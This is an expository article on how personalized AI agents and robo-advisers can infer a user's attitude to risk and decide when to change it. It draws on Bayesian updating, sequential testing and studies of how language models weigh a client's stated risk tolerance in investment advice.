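*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that adapt to their users, notes that stated preferences are often highly informative but scarce, so developers frequently infer preferences from behaviour. Bayes' rule can combine both kinds of evidence into a probability that the user belongs to each class. The agent starts with the share of all users in each class, multiplies it by the probability that someone in that class would say and do what this user has said and done, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

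The following example uses invented numbers. A travel agent sorts its users into three classes and believes the following about them.

| | Cautious | Middle | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all users | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of calling themselves cautious | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Chance of booking a tight connection when offered one | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A traveller calls themselves cautious, then books the tight connection on eight trips out of ten.

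The first step uses only the self-report. Multiplying the first two rows gives 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 for cautious, 0.125 for middle and 0.02 for bold. Dividing each by their total, 0.325, gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.38 and 0.06. Before any bookings, the traveller is probably as cautious as they say, but this is far from certain.

If p is the chance that a user books a tight connection, the probability of a particular sequence of eight tight bookings and two long layovers is p⁸ × (1 − p)². This is 0.2⁸ × 0.8² ≈ 0.0000016 for a cautious user, about 0.00098 for a middle user and about 0.0067 for a bold user. The agent multiplies its starting probabilities by these values and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives about 0.001 for cautious, 0.48 for middle and 0.52 for bold.

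The bookings leave almost no probability on the class the traveller chose, but the self-report still affects how likely each of the other two classes is. Without the self-report, the probability of bold would have been 0.73.

### How much ten bookings are worth

The calculation treats every booking as independent evidence. That is often wrong, because a single cause unrelated to risk, such as a regular Monday meeting, can affect many bookings.

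A simple correction is to raise the probability of the bookings to a power below 1. If the developer thinks the ten bookings provide only as much information as three independent ones, the power is 0.3. The three probabilities become 0.018, 0.125 and 0.22, which are much closer together, so the bookings have less influence on the result. The table shows how the result for the same traveller changes with the power.

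| Ten bookings count as | Cautious | Middle | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 independent bookings | 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0 (self-report only) | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.06 |

With no discount, bold is the traveller's most likely class. If the ten bookings count as three independent ones, the traveller is probably in the middle class, and the chance that they are as cautious as they say rises from about one in 900 to one in seven. The traveller's words and actions are the same in every row, so the difference in results comes entirely from the discount the developer chooses. In this example, bold is the most likely class only if the bookings count as more than about 9.5, and cautious is the most likely only if they count as less than about 0.6. An agent that put this traveller in the bold class would be assuming that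 the bookings are almost completely independent.

Statisticians call the result a tempered or power posterior. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that Bayes' rule assumes the model describes exactly how the data arose, which is almost never true, and that a power below 1 guards against the resulting overconfidence. Miller and Dunson (2015) justify the method under a weaker assumption in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*. They suppose that the model would produce data close to the observed data, rather than exactly those data, and show that raising the probability to a fractional power then gives approximately the right answer. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) cites a use that closely resembles the travel agent's, in which researchers add biased observational data to the results of a randomised trial. A booking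 history is also observational data, unless the agent has varied the options at random.

The hard part is choosing the power. If it is too high, the agent will be too sure of itself, and if it is too low, the agent will waste good evidence, as *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (2017) points out. One way to choose it is to estimate how strongly a user's bookings resemble one another for reasons unrelated to risk. If any two of them have a correlation of r for such reasons, the average of k bookings is as informative as

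k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. When r = 0.26, ten bookings are worth three. A hundred bookings are worth only 3.7, and no number of them is ever worth more than 3.8. A developer who kept the power at 0.3 as the log grew would count a hundred bookings as thirty and become far too confident. The power has to fall as the log gets longer. Jewson makes the general point that collecting more data usually doesn't repair a model that is wrong.

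Seeing different kinds of trips helps more than seeing additional trips of the same kind. To estimate r, the developer could compare how well one booking predicts another with the same route and deadline, and how well it predicts a booking for a different kind of trip. If the first prediction is much better, much of the pattern comes from the route or the deadline, and the developer should discount the log heavily.

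The example also assumes that a single attitude to risk lies behind both the self-report and the bookings, and no discount on the bookings fixes that. Even without random error, self-reports and choice tasks would have a correlation of only about 0.38. A more realistic model would give each user a general attitude to risk and a separate, related one for flights. The self-report would then be evidence mainly about the general attitude, and the bookings mainly about the one for flights. Ten tight connections could make the agent fairly sure of how this traveller likes to fly while barely changing its estimate of how they would like to invest.

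The developer also needs a source for the numbers in the first table. The developer can't observe a user's true class, and so can't count how many cautious people call themselves cautious. The best substitute may be to take a group of users who have answered several questions and made choices in varied conditions, and estimate their classes from all of that evidence together.

### A robo-adviser that pays to ask

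An agent can ask the user to make a choice instead of waiting for evidence to arrive, although every request takes up some of the user's time. Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019), in *Robo-advising*, accounted for this time in a model of a robo-adviser, an automated service that manages investments. The robo-adviser learns how risk averse its client is from the portfolios they pick.

Each month the market is in one of several states, such as low, medium or high volatility. The client may have a different risk aversion in each, since investors tend to take more risk when markets have done well. The robo-adviser follows these steps:

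1. It looks at the current market state and checks how many times it has asked the client to choose a portfolio in that state.
2. If the number is below a limit, C, it asks again, and the client pays the cost of an hour or so of research.
3. It works out which risk aversion would make the chosen portfolio the best one, and averages this value with those from the client's earlier choices in the same state.
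4. Once it has asked C times, it stops asking in that state. It rounds the average to the nearest value on a list of possible risk aversions and picks the best portfolio for that value itself.

For the third step, the simulations use a version of the mean-variance rule that sets the best share in stocks at the expected excess return divided by 2θ times the variance. Here θ is the client's risk aversion, and its values are half as large as in the earlier version of the rule. In the medium market, stocks earn 0.675 percentage points a month more than the safe asset, with a monthly volatility of 4%. If a client puts 50% in stocks, that implies a θ of 0.00675 / (2 × 0.50 × 0.04²) ≈ 4.2. If they choose 30% the next time, that implies a θ of 7.0. The average of the two is 5.6, so the robo-adviser would put about 38% in stocks.

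Alsabah and colleagues prove that this method eventually does almost as well as an adviser who knew the client's risk aversion from the start. Choose a small shortfall ε and a small probability δ. With a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, the robo-adviser's expected results over the next τ months are within ε of the ideal, in all but a limited number of months. Up to a constant factor, that number is at most

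(τ² × r × total number of questions / ε) × ln(1/δ),

where r is the largest possible monthly gain or loss in the client's satisfaction. The limit is tighter than for most learning problems of this type because a small investor's trades don't move the market, so a mistake this month doesn't make next month's market any worse.

The number of questions needed depends on how erratic the client is and how precisely the robo-adviser wants to know their attitude. If the client's mistakes have a variance of σ² and neighbouring values on the list are ξ apart, the robo-adviser needs at most 1 + 4σ²/(δξ²) questions to find the right value with probability 1 − δ. In the simulations, clients' mistakes ranged up to 3 in either direction, a variance of about 3.1, and the values on the list were 0.1 apart. For 95% certainty, the limit is then almost 25,000 questions in each market state. With only five values,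 about 1.5 apart, it falls to about 110, which is another argument for coarse classes.

These are worst-case limits, and the simulated robo-adviser needed far less. With C set at five, its yearly results came close to the ideal within two years. Each question cost the client 0.08% of their portfolio, which on a $37,500 investment equals an hour of the median American household's income. The robo-adviser did better than clients who chose for themselves every month, even when choosing cost them nothing, because averaging removed much of the random error in their decisions.

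But that last result follows largely from the model's assumption that clients make mistakes but are right on average. A client who regularly takes more risk after losses than they had planned, as the currency traders did, isn't right on average, and the robo-adviser would learn this habit as if it were their attitude to risk. Alsabah and colleagues say their analysis extends easily to clients who are consistently too bold or too cautious, but the robo-adviser would need to know the size of this bias, which it can't infer from the client's choices alone.

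The method also makes two assumptions that would often fail with real clients. The first is that every portfolio corresponds to exactly one risk aversion, which isn't true for clients who hold 100% in stocks and can't borrow to hold more. The second is that the client and the robo-adviser expect the same returns, since a portfolio reveals a client's risk aversion only if their beliefs are known. In addition, the robo-adviser never asks again in a market state after C questions there, so if the client loses their job or has a child, it will keep investing based on their old risk aversion.

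The model doesn't use a self-report, but a developer could easily add one by counting the client's questionnaire answer as the first few choices in the average. If a typical self-report has a reliability of 0.61 and a single choice has a reliability of 0.25, the answer should count as about 4.7 choices by the Spearman–Brown formula. The robo-adviser would start from the self-report, and by the tenth choice the client's choices would have about twice the weight of the answer. The developer would still have to translate "fairly cautious" into a value of θ, and the same discount for repetitive choices would apply.

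### When the agent doesn't know what the user values

The robo-adviser can infer risk aversion because the client's goal, making money, is already known. A travel agent often lacks information about how much its user dislikes waiting, early mornings or a missed dinner. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the basic problem as ill-posed, because many preferences can produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows the same difficulty in a more general form.

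Most of these methods assume that the person maximises the expected value of whatever they care about. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) points out that this assumption can confuse what users value with how they weigh uncertainty. For example, a traveller might always choose the three-hour layover because they hate the risk of missing a plane. A program that assumes risk neutrality may infer that they don't mind waiting. It could then book them a long layover on a route where flights leave every half hour, so a missed connection hardly matters.

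Ignoring risk attitudes can also make a method perform badly. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested methods on recordings of simulated experts that avoided risk. A method that had learned how its environment worked from risk-neutral data did poorly. Another, which modelled the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average, did better than the other methods that learned from fixed recordings.

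In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) use separate functions for the reward each action brings and for how much the person values each possible total reward. The second is called the utility function. If it curves downwards, so that each extra unit of reward adds less value than the one before, the person is risk averse. They assume that the observer knows the rewards and has to learn only the utility function.

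In the model, a person's willingness to take risks can depend on what they have already won. Someone with nothing might prefer a sure €50 to a gamble on €150, but take the gamble if they already had €1,000. When Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people from their laboratory how they would play a short game, ten gave answers that depended on their winnings so far. The group was small and unrepresentative, but the result suggests that an agent should record a user's recent gains and losses along with their choices. The model can't be used to distinguish a considered preference of this kind from a plan abandoned after a loss, since both appear as choices that depend on past results.

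Lazzati and Metelli also show that a person's choices in one setting aren't enough to identify their utility function. Two functions can explain those choices equally well and still imply completely different behaviour when the odds or the rewards change. Observing the person's best choices in every possible setting would identify the function. No agent will have that much data, but the result suggests that an agent should look for choices made in varied settings.

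If the traveller takes the tight connection ten times when the chance of missing it is 5%, the agent learns that they accept a 5% risk for the time saved. But a person whose limit is 10% would have made the same ten bookings as a person whose limit is 40%. One offer with a 20% risk would distinguish them, so it would be more informative than another ten offers at 5%. The risk already varies between airports and schedules, so the agent can learn this without creating dangerous options, by focusing on the trips where cautious and bold users would choose differently.

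Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same idea to choose questions. They start with a fixed list of risk profiles, each a rule for scoring how bad a range of possible losses is. One might use the average of the worst 10% of losses, and another the distance between the best and worst results. All profiles start out equally likely. In each round, the program usually finds the two most likely profiles and asks the user to choose between the two portfolios that best distinguish them. Occasionally it picks two profiles at random instead, so that an early mistake doesn't rule out the right one.

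After each answer, the program raises the probability of the profiles that agree with it and lowers that of the others. In the simulations the adjustment was deliberately small, as if people chose the portfolio they really preferred only 55% of the time. One answer changes the odds between two profiles by a factor of 0.55/0.45 ≈ 1.22. If two profiles start out equally likely, one needs about 15 more answers in its favour than the other to reach a probability of 95%. Liu and colleagues warn that larger adjustments can make the program overconfident. Here, making the adjustment smaller is equivalent to raising the probability of the evidence to a power below 1.

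They prove that the probability of the correct profile approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of questions grows, provided the user reliably chooses their preferred option more than half the time. In simulations, about 100 questions were enough even for a user who chose their preferred option only 60% of the time, but most people would answer far fewer questions about their investments. No real users took part, and the theory would not fit a person who misread the tables of losses the same way every time, because their errors wouldn't cancel out.

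A high probability in this method also means only that a profile fits the evidence better than the others on the list. When a simulated user's true profile wasn't on the list, the program gave a similar one a probability that again approached 1. A developer should therefore also check how often the most probable profile correctly predicts the user's next choice. If a profile has a probability of 99% but predicts choices little better than a coin toss, either the user is choosing almost at random or the list is missing the profile they need.

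All of these methods have trouble with beginners. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people are good at getting what they want, but a first-time investor or a new user of a coding agent is still finding out what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who starts out making poor choices and improves. It proves that some methods succeed under particular assumptions about how the person learns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. This is a reason for an agent with a new user to rely on the self-report at first and to give later choices more weight than early ones. A beginner who takes large risks in the first month and small ones in the sixth may have had the same attitude throughout and only recently learned how to act on it.

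## How strong and how lasting must a mismatch be before the profile changes?

Which profile an agent should use depends on both how likely each class is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the traveller's ten bookings all count as independent evidence, the probability is 0.52 that the traveller is bold and 0.48 that they are middle. An agent that always picked the most likely class would treat them as bold, and it would be wrong almost half the time.

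### Turning costs into thresholds

Suppose the penalty is 3 for treating someone as one class bolder than they are, and 1 for treating them as one class more cautious. A mistake of two classes doubles the penalty. These numbers are invented, but any rule for changing profiles implies some penalties like them, even if the developer never writes them down.

Let C, M and B be the probabilities that the user is cautious, middle and bold. The table gives the traveller's expected loss under each profile, both when their ten bookings count as ten independent ones and when they count as only three.

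| Profile used | Expected cost | Bookings count as 10 | Bookings count as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | M + 2B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Middle | 3C + B | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Bold | 6C + 3M | 1.43 | 2.85 |

The middle profile is the cheapest in both cases, even though bold is the most likely class in the first.

The same losses give a threshold for each change. Moving a user from middle to bold reduces the loss by 1 if they are bold and increases it by 3 if they aren't, so the move is worthwhile if B > 3(1 − B), or B > 0.75. Moving a user from middle to cautious reduces the loss by 3 if they are cautious and increases it by 1 if they aren't, so that move is worthwhile if 3C > 1 − C, or C > 0.25. The agent therefore needs three times as high a probability to make a user's profile bolder as to make it more cautious.

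If treating someone too boldly is k times as bad as treating them too cautiously, the thresholds are k/(k + 1) for the move to bold and 1/(k + 1) for the move to cautious. For the traveller, the middle profile is best in both columns for any k between about 1.1 and 6, so a developer who is unsure whether k should be 2 or 5 would make the same choice either way.

The ratio matters more for a user the agent knows nothing about. In the example, 30% of all users are cautious, which is above the threshold of 0.25, so the agent should start a new user in the cautious class even though the middle class is the largest. It should start them in the middle class only if k is below about 2.3.

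### Why changing should cost something

Changing a profile has drawbacks, even if the new profile is right. The American robo-adviser Wealthfront explains in *What happens when you change the allocation or risk score* that a taxable portfolio may take a long time to reach its new mix, because the software tries to avoid selling investments at a taxable profit. Clients with more than $5,000 can choose a faster change, but they may then owe more tax. Retirement accounts usually switch within one trading day. A travel agent's client owes no tax when their profile changes, but has to get used to different suggestions.

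If changing a user's class carries a penalty of 0.4, moving from middle to bold is worthwhile only if B is greater than 3(1 − B) + 0.4, which raises the threshold for B from 0.75 to 0.85. The threshold for C, which governs moves from middle to cautious, rises from 0.25 to 0.35. The penalty also applies to moves back to middle, so a user in the bold class should return only when B falls below 0.65, and a user in the cautious class only when C falls below 0.15.

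| Change | Without a switching cost | With a switching cost of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle to bold | B above 0.75 | B above 0.85 |
| Bold to middle | B below 0.75 | B below 0.65 |
| Middle to cautious | C above 0.25 | C above 0.35 |
| Cautious to middle | C below 0.25 | C below 0.15 |

The gap between the thresholds keeps the agent from repeatedly moving a user between classes. Suppose the agent has just moved someone to bold at a probability of 0.85. Choosing a single long layover would lower the probability to about 0.69, and choosing a tight connection on the next trip would raise it to about 0.78. Without the gap, the agent would move this user to middle and back to bold within two trips, instead of leaving them in bold throughout.

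The penalty for switching classes also affects the traveller. C was 0.55 after the self-report alone, so the agent would have started them in the cautious class. It moves them to middle only if C falls below 0.15. If the ten bookings count as three independent ones, C is 0.14 and the agent only just makes the change, but if they count as two and a half, the traveller stays in the cautious class. A developer who relies on this rule should check how many changes depend on such a narrow margin.

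Switching profiles causes a loss once, while a wrong profile does harm for as long as the agent uses it. The 3 and the 1 should therefore count the harm over the whole period until the agent is likely to review the profile. If that period were ten times as long, both numbers would be ten times as large, and a loss of 0.4 from switching would hardly affect the thresholds.

### Is too much risk worse than too little?

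The philosopher Lara Buchak has given the best-known argument that one kind of mistake about a person's attitude to risk is worse than the other. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) imagines an acquaintance who has hurt their shoulder. The injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave a spasm moderately painful and a pulled muscle mildly painful. A person could reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks they should choose ice for an acquaintance whose attitude to risk they don't know.

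Buchak generalises this into the Risk Principle. When we choose for someone, we should choose as they would if we know their attitude to risk, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This rules out extremes, such as never leaving the house for fear of an accident, and we may still use heat if a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

Buchak distinguishes attitudes to risk from tastes. If we don't know whether an acquaintance prefers chocolate or vanilla ice cream, learning that most people prefer chocolate gives us a good reason to buy chocolate. But if a sizeable minority would refuse a risk, the fact that most people would accept it is not a good reason to impose it. The 3-to-1 cost ratio makes this idea precise by ruling out the bold profile whenever there is at least a 25% chance that the user isn't bold.

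Buchak's 2017 paper gives a reason for favouring caution, although Clatterbuck and colleagues and *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a philosophical survey, both object that Buchak doesn't justify it. Whoever chooses for another person may later have to explain why they didn't choose differently, and Buchak holds that a bad result needs a stronger explanation than a good one. Someone in intense pain after using heat is unlikely to accept that it might have cured a spasm, but someone in moderate pain after using ice can more easily accept that ice was the safer choice.

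That reason explains why people complain more about losses than about missed gains, but not why an agent should weigh the two so differently. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a client with an overly cautious financial planner also has a real complaint, because the planner has denied them a chance at something they value. Future income and past savings are the same kind of good. Treating the loss of savings as much worse than the loss of future income already assumes a cautious view of risk, so it can't be a neutral argument for caution.

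Evidence about how people behave doesn't settle the question. A meta-analysis cited in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* found that people are sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves and sometimes bolder, with no consistent pattern. The survey paper also describes an argument that risk seeking can be right for someone who is badly off, if the gamble offers a chance of a minimally decent life and the safe option doesn't.

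Too much caution can be very expensive over a lifetime. In the Charles Schwab menu, the conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year and the aggressive one 10%. Over 30 years, $10,000 would grow to about $103,000 at the conservative rate and $174,000 at the aggressive rate, so a bold saver whom an adviser wrongly classed as cautious would end up with about 40% less. This comparison uses hypothetical past returns and ignores fees, and someone who might have sold everything during the aggressive portfolio's 44.4% fall shouldn't count on the larger sum.

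Being cautious also sacrifices more when a choice is repeated, as it did for Thoma's rescue centre. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin flip that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails, which many people would refuse. A hundred such flips gain $12,500 on average and have only about a 7% chance of losing money, so an agent that refuses each flip may be turning down a package that its user would gladly accept.

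So no single ratio suits every decision. A ratio of 3 or more makes sense if a loss would be large and hard to reverse, as for someone who needs their savings to buy a house next year. A ratio close to 1 seems more reasonable for a young saver with a secure income and 30 years to invest. For ordinary flights, the developer can estimate the ratio by asking users which they regret more, a missed connection or an unnecessary afternoon in an airport.

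According to Wealthfront's *Form ADV Part 2A* (2024), a brochure it must file with the American regulator, a client who accepts a lot of risk in one answer and very little in another gets a risk score below the weighted average of their answers. This caution is sensible if conflicting answers mean the client doesn't understand the risks. If the inconsistency is only random error, the rule gives clients who answer carelessly a more cautious portfolio than equally bold clients who answer with care.

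### How many choices are enough?

An agent sees bookings one at a time and could check after each one whether it has enough evidence to change the profile. Ordinary significance tests don't suit this, because they assume a number of observations fixed in advance. If an agent ran a test with a 5% error rate after every booking and acted on the first positive result, it would wrongly change the profiles of far more than 5% of users.

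The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War, while looking for ways to inspect military supplies without testing more items than necessary. His sequential test compares two hypotheses by keeping a running score. After each observation, it adds the logarithm of how much more likely that observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. The test stops when the score reaches an upper or lower boundary.

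In the travel example, a middle user books the tight connection half the time and a bold user books it 80% of the time. A tight booking is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely from a bold user as from a middle user, so it adds ln 1.6 ≈ 0.47 to the score. A long layover is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as likely, so it adds ln 0.4 ≈ −0.92, which cancels almost two tight connections.

The boundaries depend on the error rates that the developer will accept. Suppose the agent may wrongly move 5% of middle users to bold and wrongly leave 20% of bold users in the middle class. Wald's boundaries are then

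- upper: ln(0.80/0.05) ≈ 2.77, where the agent concludes that the user is bold;
- lower: ln(0.20/0.95) ≈ −1.56, where it concludes that the user is middle.

Six tight connections in a row give a score of 2.82, which ends the test, while five give 2.35, which isn't enough. A middle user has only a 1.6% chance of starting with six in a row, while a bold user has a 26% chance.

The traveller booked eight tight connections and two long layovers. If the long layovers were on the third and seventh trips, the score after ten trips is 8 × 0.47 − 2 × 0.92 ≈ 1.9. That is well below the boundary of 2.77, so the agent should leave the profile alone and keep watching. Two more tight connections would take the score over the boundary.

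The order of the choices can change the result. If the traveller had booked the tight connection on the first six trips, the test would have ended there and the agent would not have counted the later layovers. This is a consequence of deciding early, though it seems unfair to someone who makes the same ten bookings in a different order. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The average is about ten bookings for a bold user and six for a middle one, according to Wald's approximations.

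The test ignores the self-report, unlike the calculation with Bayes' rule. In this example, six tight connections in a row would give a user who had answered no questions an 87% probability of being bold, above the threshold of 85%. For a user who had called themselves cautious, the probability would be only 73%, and it would take two more bookings, or eight in a row, to pass the threshold. A developer who thinks a self-report deserves more weight than that should revise the assumption about how often bold people call themselves cautious.

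Wald's test also treats each booking as independent, and its error rates don't hold if the bookings are related. Suppose any two bookings have a correlation of 0.26 for reasons unrelated to risk, as in the example where ten bookings counted as three. Even an endless series of tight connections is then worth no more than about 3.8 independent ones, for a score of 1.8. That isn't enough evidence to call the user bold, so however often they flew to the same Monday meeting, the agent would also need to see their choices on other kinds of trips.

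People's attitudes to risk change, so an agent needs to repeat the test, but each run is another chance to make a mistake. If the agent ran the test ten times for a user whose true profile is middle, it would have about a 40% chance of wrongly moving them to bold at some point. A developer who plans to repeat the test should set a much lower error rate for each run or require a minimum time between profile changes.

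### When to look again

*Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) gives a reason to ask about a client's attitude to risk less often than the client would tolerate. Its robo-adviser uses the client's latest answer until the next contact. It misses changes in the client's life if it waits too long, but if it asks too often, it picks up the client's reactions to recent market returns.

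In their model, a client's actual risk aversion changes with age, the state of the economy and personal circumstances. What the client tells the robo-adviser also depends on how the market has done:

stated risk aversion = actual risk aversion × exp(−β × average surprise)

The average surprise is how far monthly returns since the last contact were, on average, above or below what the client should have expected, and β is how strongly the client reacts. Suppose β is 4 and the market's volatility is 20% a year, or about 5.8% a month. After one month with returns 5.8 points below expectations, the client overstates their risk aversion by about 26%. Over four months, good and bad surprises partly cancel out. In an equally unusual four-month period, returns would average 2.9 points a month below expectations, and the client would overstate their risk aversion by only about 12%.

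Capponi and colleagues measure how far the robo-adviser's estimate of the client's risk tolerance is from the truth, as a share of the true value. For contacts φ months apart, the average gap is roughly

0.8 × [(1 − q) × b/√φ + q × √(b²/φ + s²)].

Here b is β times the monthly volatility, and s is the typical size of a change in the client's attitude caused by personal circumstances. The term q = p(φ − 1)/2 is the average chance that such a change has happened since the last contact, where p is the chance in any one month. The first part of the formula covers clients whose circumstances have not changed since the last contact, so only the market can distort the estimate, and the second part covers clients whose circumstances have changed.

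They prove that one interval makes this gap smallest. The proof applies to the approximation above rather than to the exact gap, although the two are close in their simulations. The best interval is longer if clients react more to returns or if markets are more volatile, and shorter if personal circumstances change more often or have larger effects. If clients didn't react to returns at all, the robo-adviser should ask constantly. If personal circumstances never affected clients' attitude to risk, it would never need to ask again.

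Capponi and colleagues' illustrations include a β of 4, a 5% chance each month that personal circumstances change the client's attitude, and an s of 0.64. With these values, the gap is about 18% if the robo-adviser asks either every month or once a year, and about 12% if it asks every four months, so monthly contact is no better than annual contact for this client.

The model assumes that clients respond to the average return since the last contact, so a longer interval smooths out their reaction. If people mostly react to last week's news, waiting a year won't help an adviser who then asks the day after a crash. The model's robo-adviser also uses only the latest answer. One that averaged several answers could ask more often without being misled so easily. Even so, an adviser should be wary of changing a profile because of one answer given after unusual returns.

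Letting clients choose when to get in touch probably makes the problem worse. Capponi and colleagues expect clients to do so after extreme returns, when they are most exuberant or most afraid. Wealthfront likewise found in its own records that more clients raised their risk scores in months when the American stock market did well, and more lowered them when it did badly, although only a small minority made such changes.

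The pattern appeared even though Wealthfront already limited such changes. In the same post, Wealthfront said its software allowed one change of risk score a month and that the company encouraged anyone who attempted more than three in a year to find another investment manager. Capponi and colleagues quote these limits as support for their result. In a more recent explanation, Wealthfront still discourages frequent changes but gives no number. It lists large changes in income, wealth or expenses as good reasons to change a score and market performance as a bad one.

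The timing of a change can matter as much as its direction. Capponi and colleagues simulated ten years of growth and recession for a client who normally holds 60% in stocks. Cutting this to 42% in every recession lowered the client's average total return from 88% to 74%. The cuts gave little protection, since the worst 1% of simulations ended with a loss of about 12% or more in either case. These results depend on the assumption that stocks earn more on average during recessions (13.7% a year) than in times of growth (8.1%).

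The low threshold for moving a user to a more cautious class is therefore a problem during a market crash. Many investors then both say and do cautious things, and a threshold of 0.25 or 0.35 would let the agent move many of them at a bad time. Raising the threshold for everyone would leave genuinely cautious people with too much risk. It would be better to treat choices made during a crash as highly correlated, since they share a cause, and to require evidence from both rising and falling markets before changing the profile.

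When a client's risk capacity changes, though, an adviser has no reason to wait for six more choices. A client who loses their job can bear less loss from that day on, whatever their attitude to risk. According to its brochure, Wealthfront emails clients every quarter to ask whether their finances or objectives have changed. Advisers can ask questions like these often, because a fall in the market is unlikely to make clients misreport facts such as whether they have had a child.

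### One kind of decision or all of them

Even strong and lasting evidence may apply to only one part of a person's life. Dohmen and colleagues found that people's willingness to take risks in one part of life has a correlation of only about 0.5 with their willingness in another, so the traveller's ten tight connections are weak evidence of how they would like to invest.

An agent can respond to the bookings with a local adjustment, which changes how it handles risk in one kind of decision and leaves the general profile alone. The travel agent would start listing the forty-minute connection first on ordinary trips. It wouldn't change the user's investments or assume they would accept the same risk on the way to a cruise. Reassignment would move the user to a different profile for everything the agent does.

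Clatterbuck and colleagues give a reason to be careful about changing a user's risk profile. Language models tend to overgeneralise from instructions, so a model told that its user is "risk tolerant" may apply the description far beyond the decisions it was based on. The researchers compare this to predicting someone's taste in music. The features that explain which rap songs a person likes may not explain which operas they like, and a recommender can't tell from the rap songs alone whether they do.

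A mistaken local adjustment also does less harm. If the travel agent misjudges its user, the user may miss a plane, but the agent can go back to longer layovers on the next trip. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent could respond to a bad outcome by telling the user how likely it was and asking whether they still want decisions like that. The answer would be more informative than a rating of the outcome, since a user may be annoyed about a missed plane and still think the risk was worth taking. Because mistakes are small and easy to reverse, the developer can use a lower switching cost, which lowers the threshold for making a trip's suggestions bolder from 0.85 towards 0.75.

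Changing a user's risk profile affects the decisions where a mistake would do the most damage. If taking too much risk with a house deposit is nine times as bad as taking too little, the agent should treat the user as bold about the deposit only if the probability that they are is above 0.9. A log of the user's flight choices can't make the agent that certain about their attitude to risk with savings.

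Requiring a mismatch in more than one kind of decision also makes accidental profile changes less likely. Suppose an agent handles five kinds of decisions for a middle user and runs Wald's test in each, with a 5% chance each time of wrongly concluding that the user is bold. An agent that reassigned users after one positive result would wrongly move about 23% of middle users, compared with about 2% if it required positive results in two kinds of decisions. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, so two kinds of decisions that share a cause, such as flights and hotels booked for the same meetings, should count as one.

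Adjusting the profile separately for each kind of decision means that a user who is bold in everything has to show it in each one. If the agent needs about ten choices of each kind, it may never learn enough about rare decisions, since most people buy only a few homes and choose a pension once or twice. Wrong guesses also do the most harm in those decisions, so the agent shouldn't simply copy a conclusion from the user's choices of flights.

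As a compromise, the agent could let evidence from one part of a user's life change its starting probabilities in another without changing the profile itself. If a user has been bold with flights and everyday purchases, the agent could start with a higher probability that they are bold with investments. It would then need fewer investment choices, though still some, to reach the same threshold. For a decision the user will make only once, the agent should rely mainly on what they say about that decision and how much they can afford to lose.

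### Criteria for changing a profile

The following criteria combine these arguments. Nobody has tested them as a set, and the figures come from the invented costs and probabilities above, so a developer would need to replace them with estimates for their own users.

1. **Cause:** the agent has checked for explanations other than risk attitude, such as deadlines, missing options and mistaken beliefs about the odds.
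2. **Strength:** after a discount for repetitive choices, the probability of the new class exceeds a threshold based on the costs of each mistake and of the change itself. In the example, this is 0.85 for a move from middle to bold and 0.35 for a move from middle to cautious.
3. **Duration:** the evidence comes from varied occasions over time and, for investments, from both rising and falling markets.
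4. **Scope:** the agent adjusts one kind of decision first. It reassigns the user only if the mismatch also appears in at least one other kind of decision that doesn't share the same cause.
5. **Capacity:** a fall in how much the user can afford to lose reduces the risk immediately, without waiting for evidence about their attitude.
6. **Stability:** after a change, the agent reverses it only if the probability falls well below the level that justified it, or if the user's circumstances change.

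## What do today's AI advisers do with a stated risk attitude?

An adviser could apply these criteria only with a record of the client's answers, choices and finances over many months. Someone who asks a chatbot how to invest usually gives it far less, perhaps a few lines about their age, savings and goals. Several research groups have tested language models on descriptions like that and found that the share the models recommend putting in stocks depends mainly on the client's stated risk tolerance.

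### One answer outweighs the rest

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) generated 1,000 fictional clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, investment timeline, risk tolerance and several other characteristics. These varied almost independently, so the researchers could separate the effect of age, for example, from that of income. Four OpenAI models then divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. Ross and Lo fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the allocations from the clients' characteristics, and calculated how much each characteristic contributed to the predictions. The table gives the contribution of self-reported risk tolerance to the predicted share in stocks.

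| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% |

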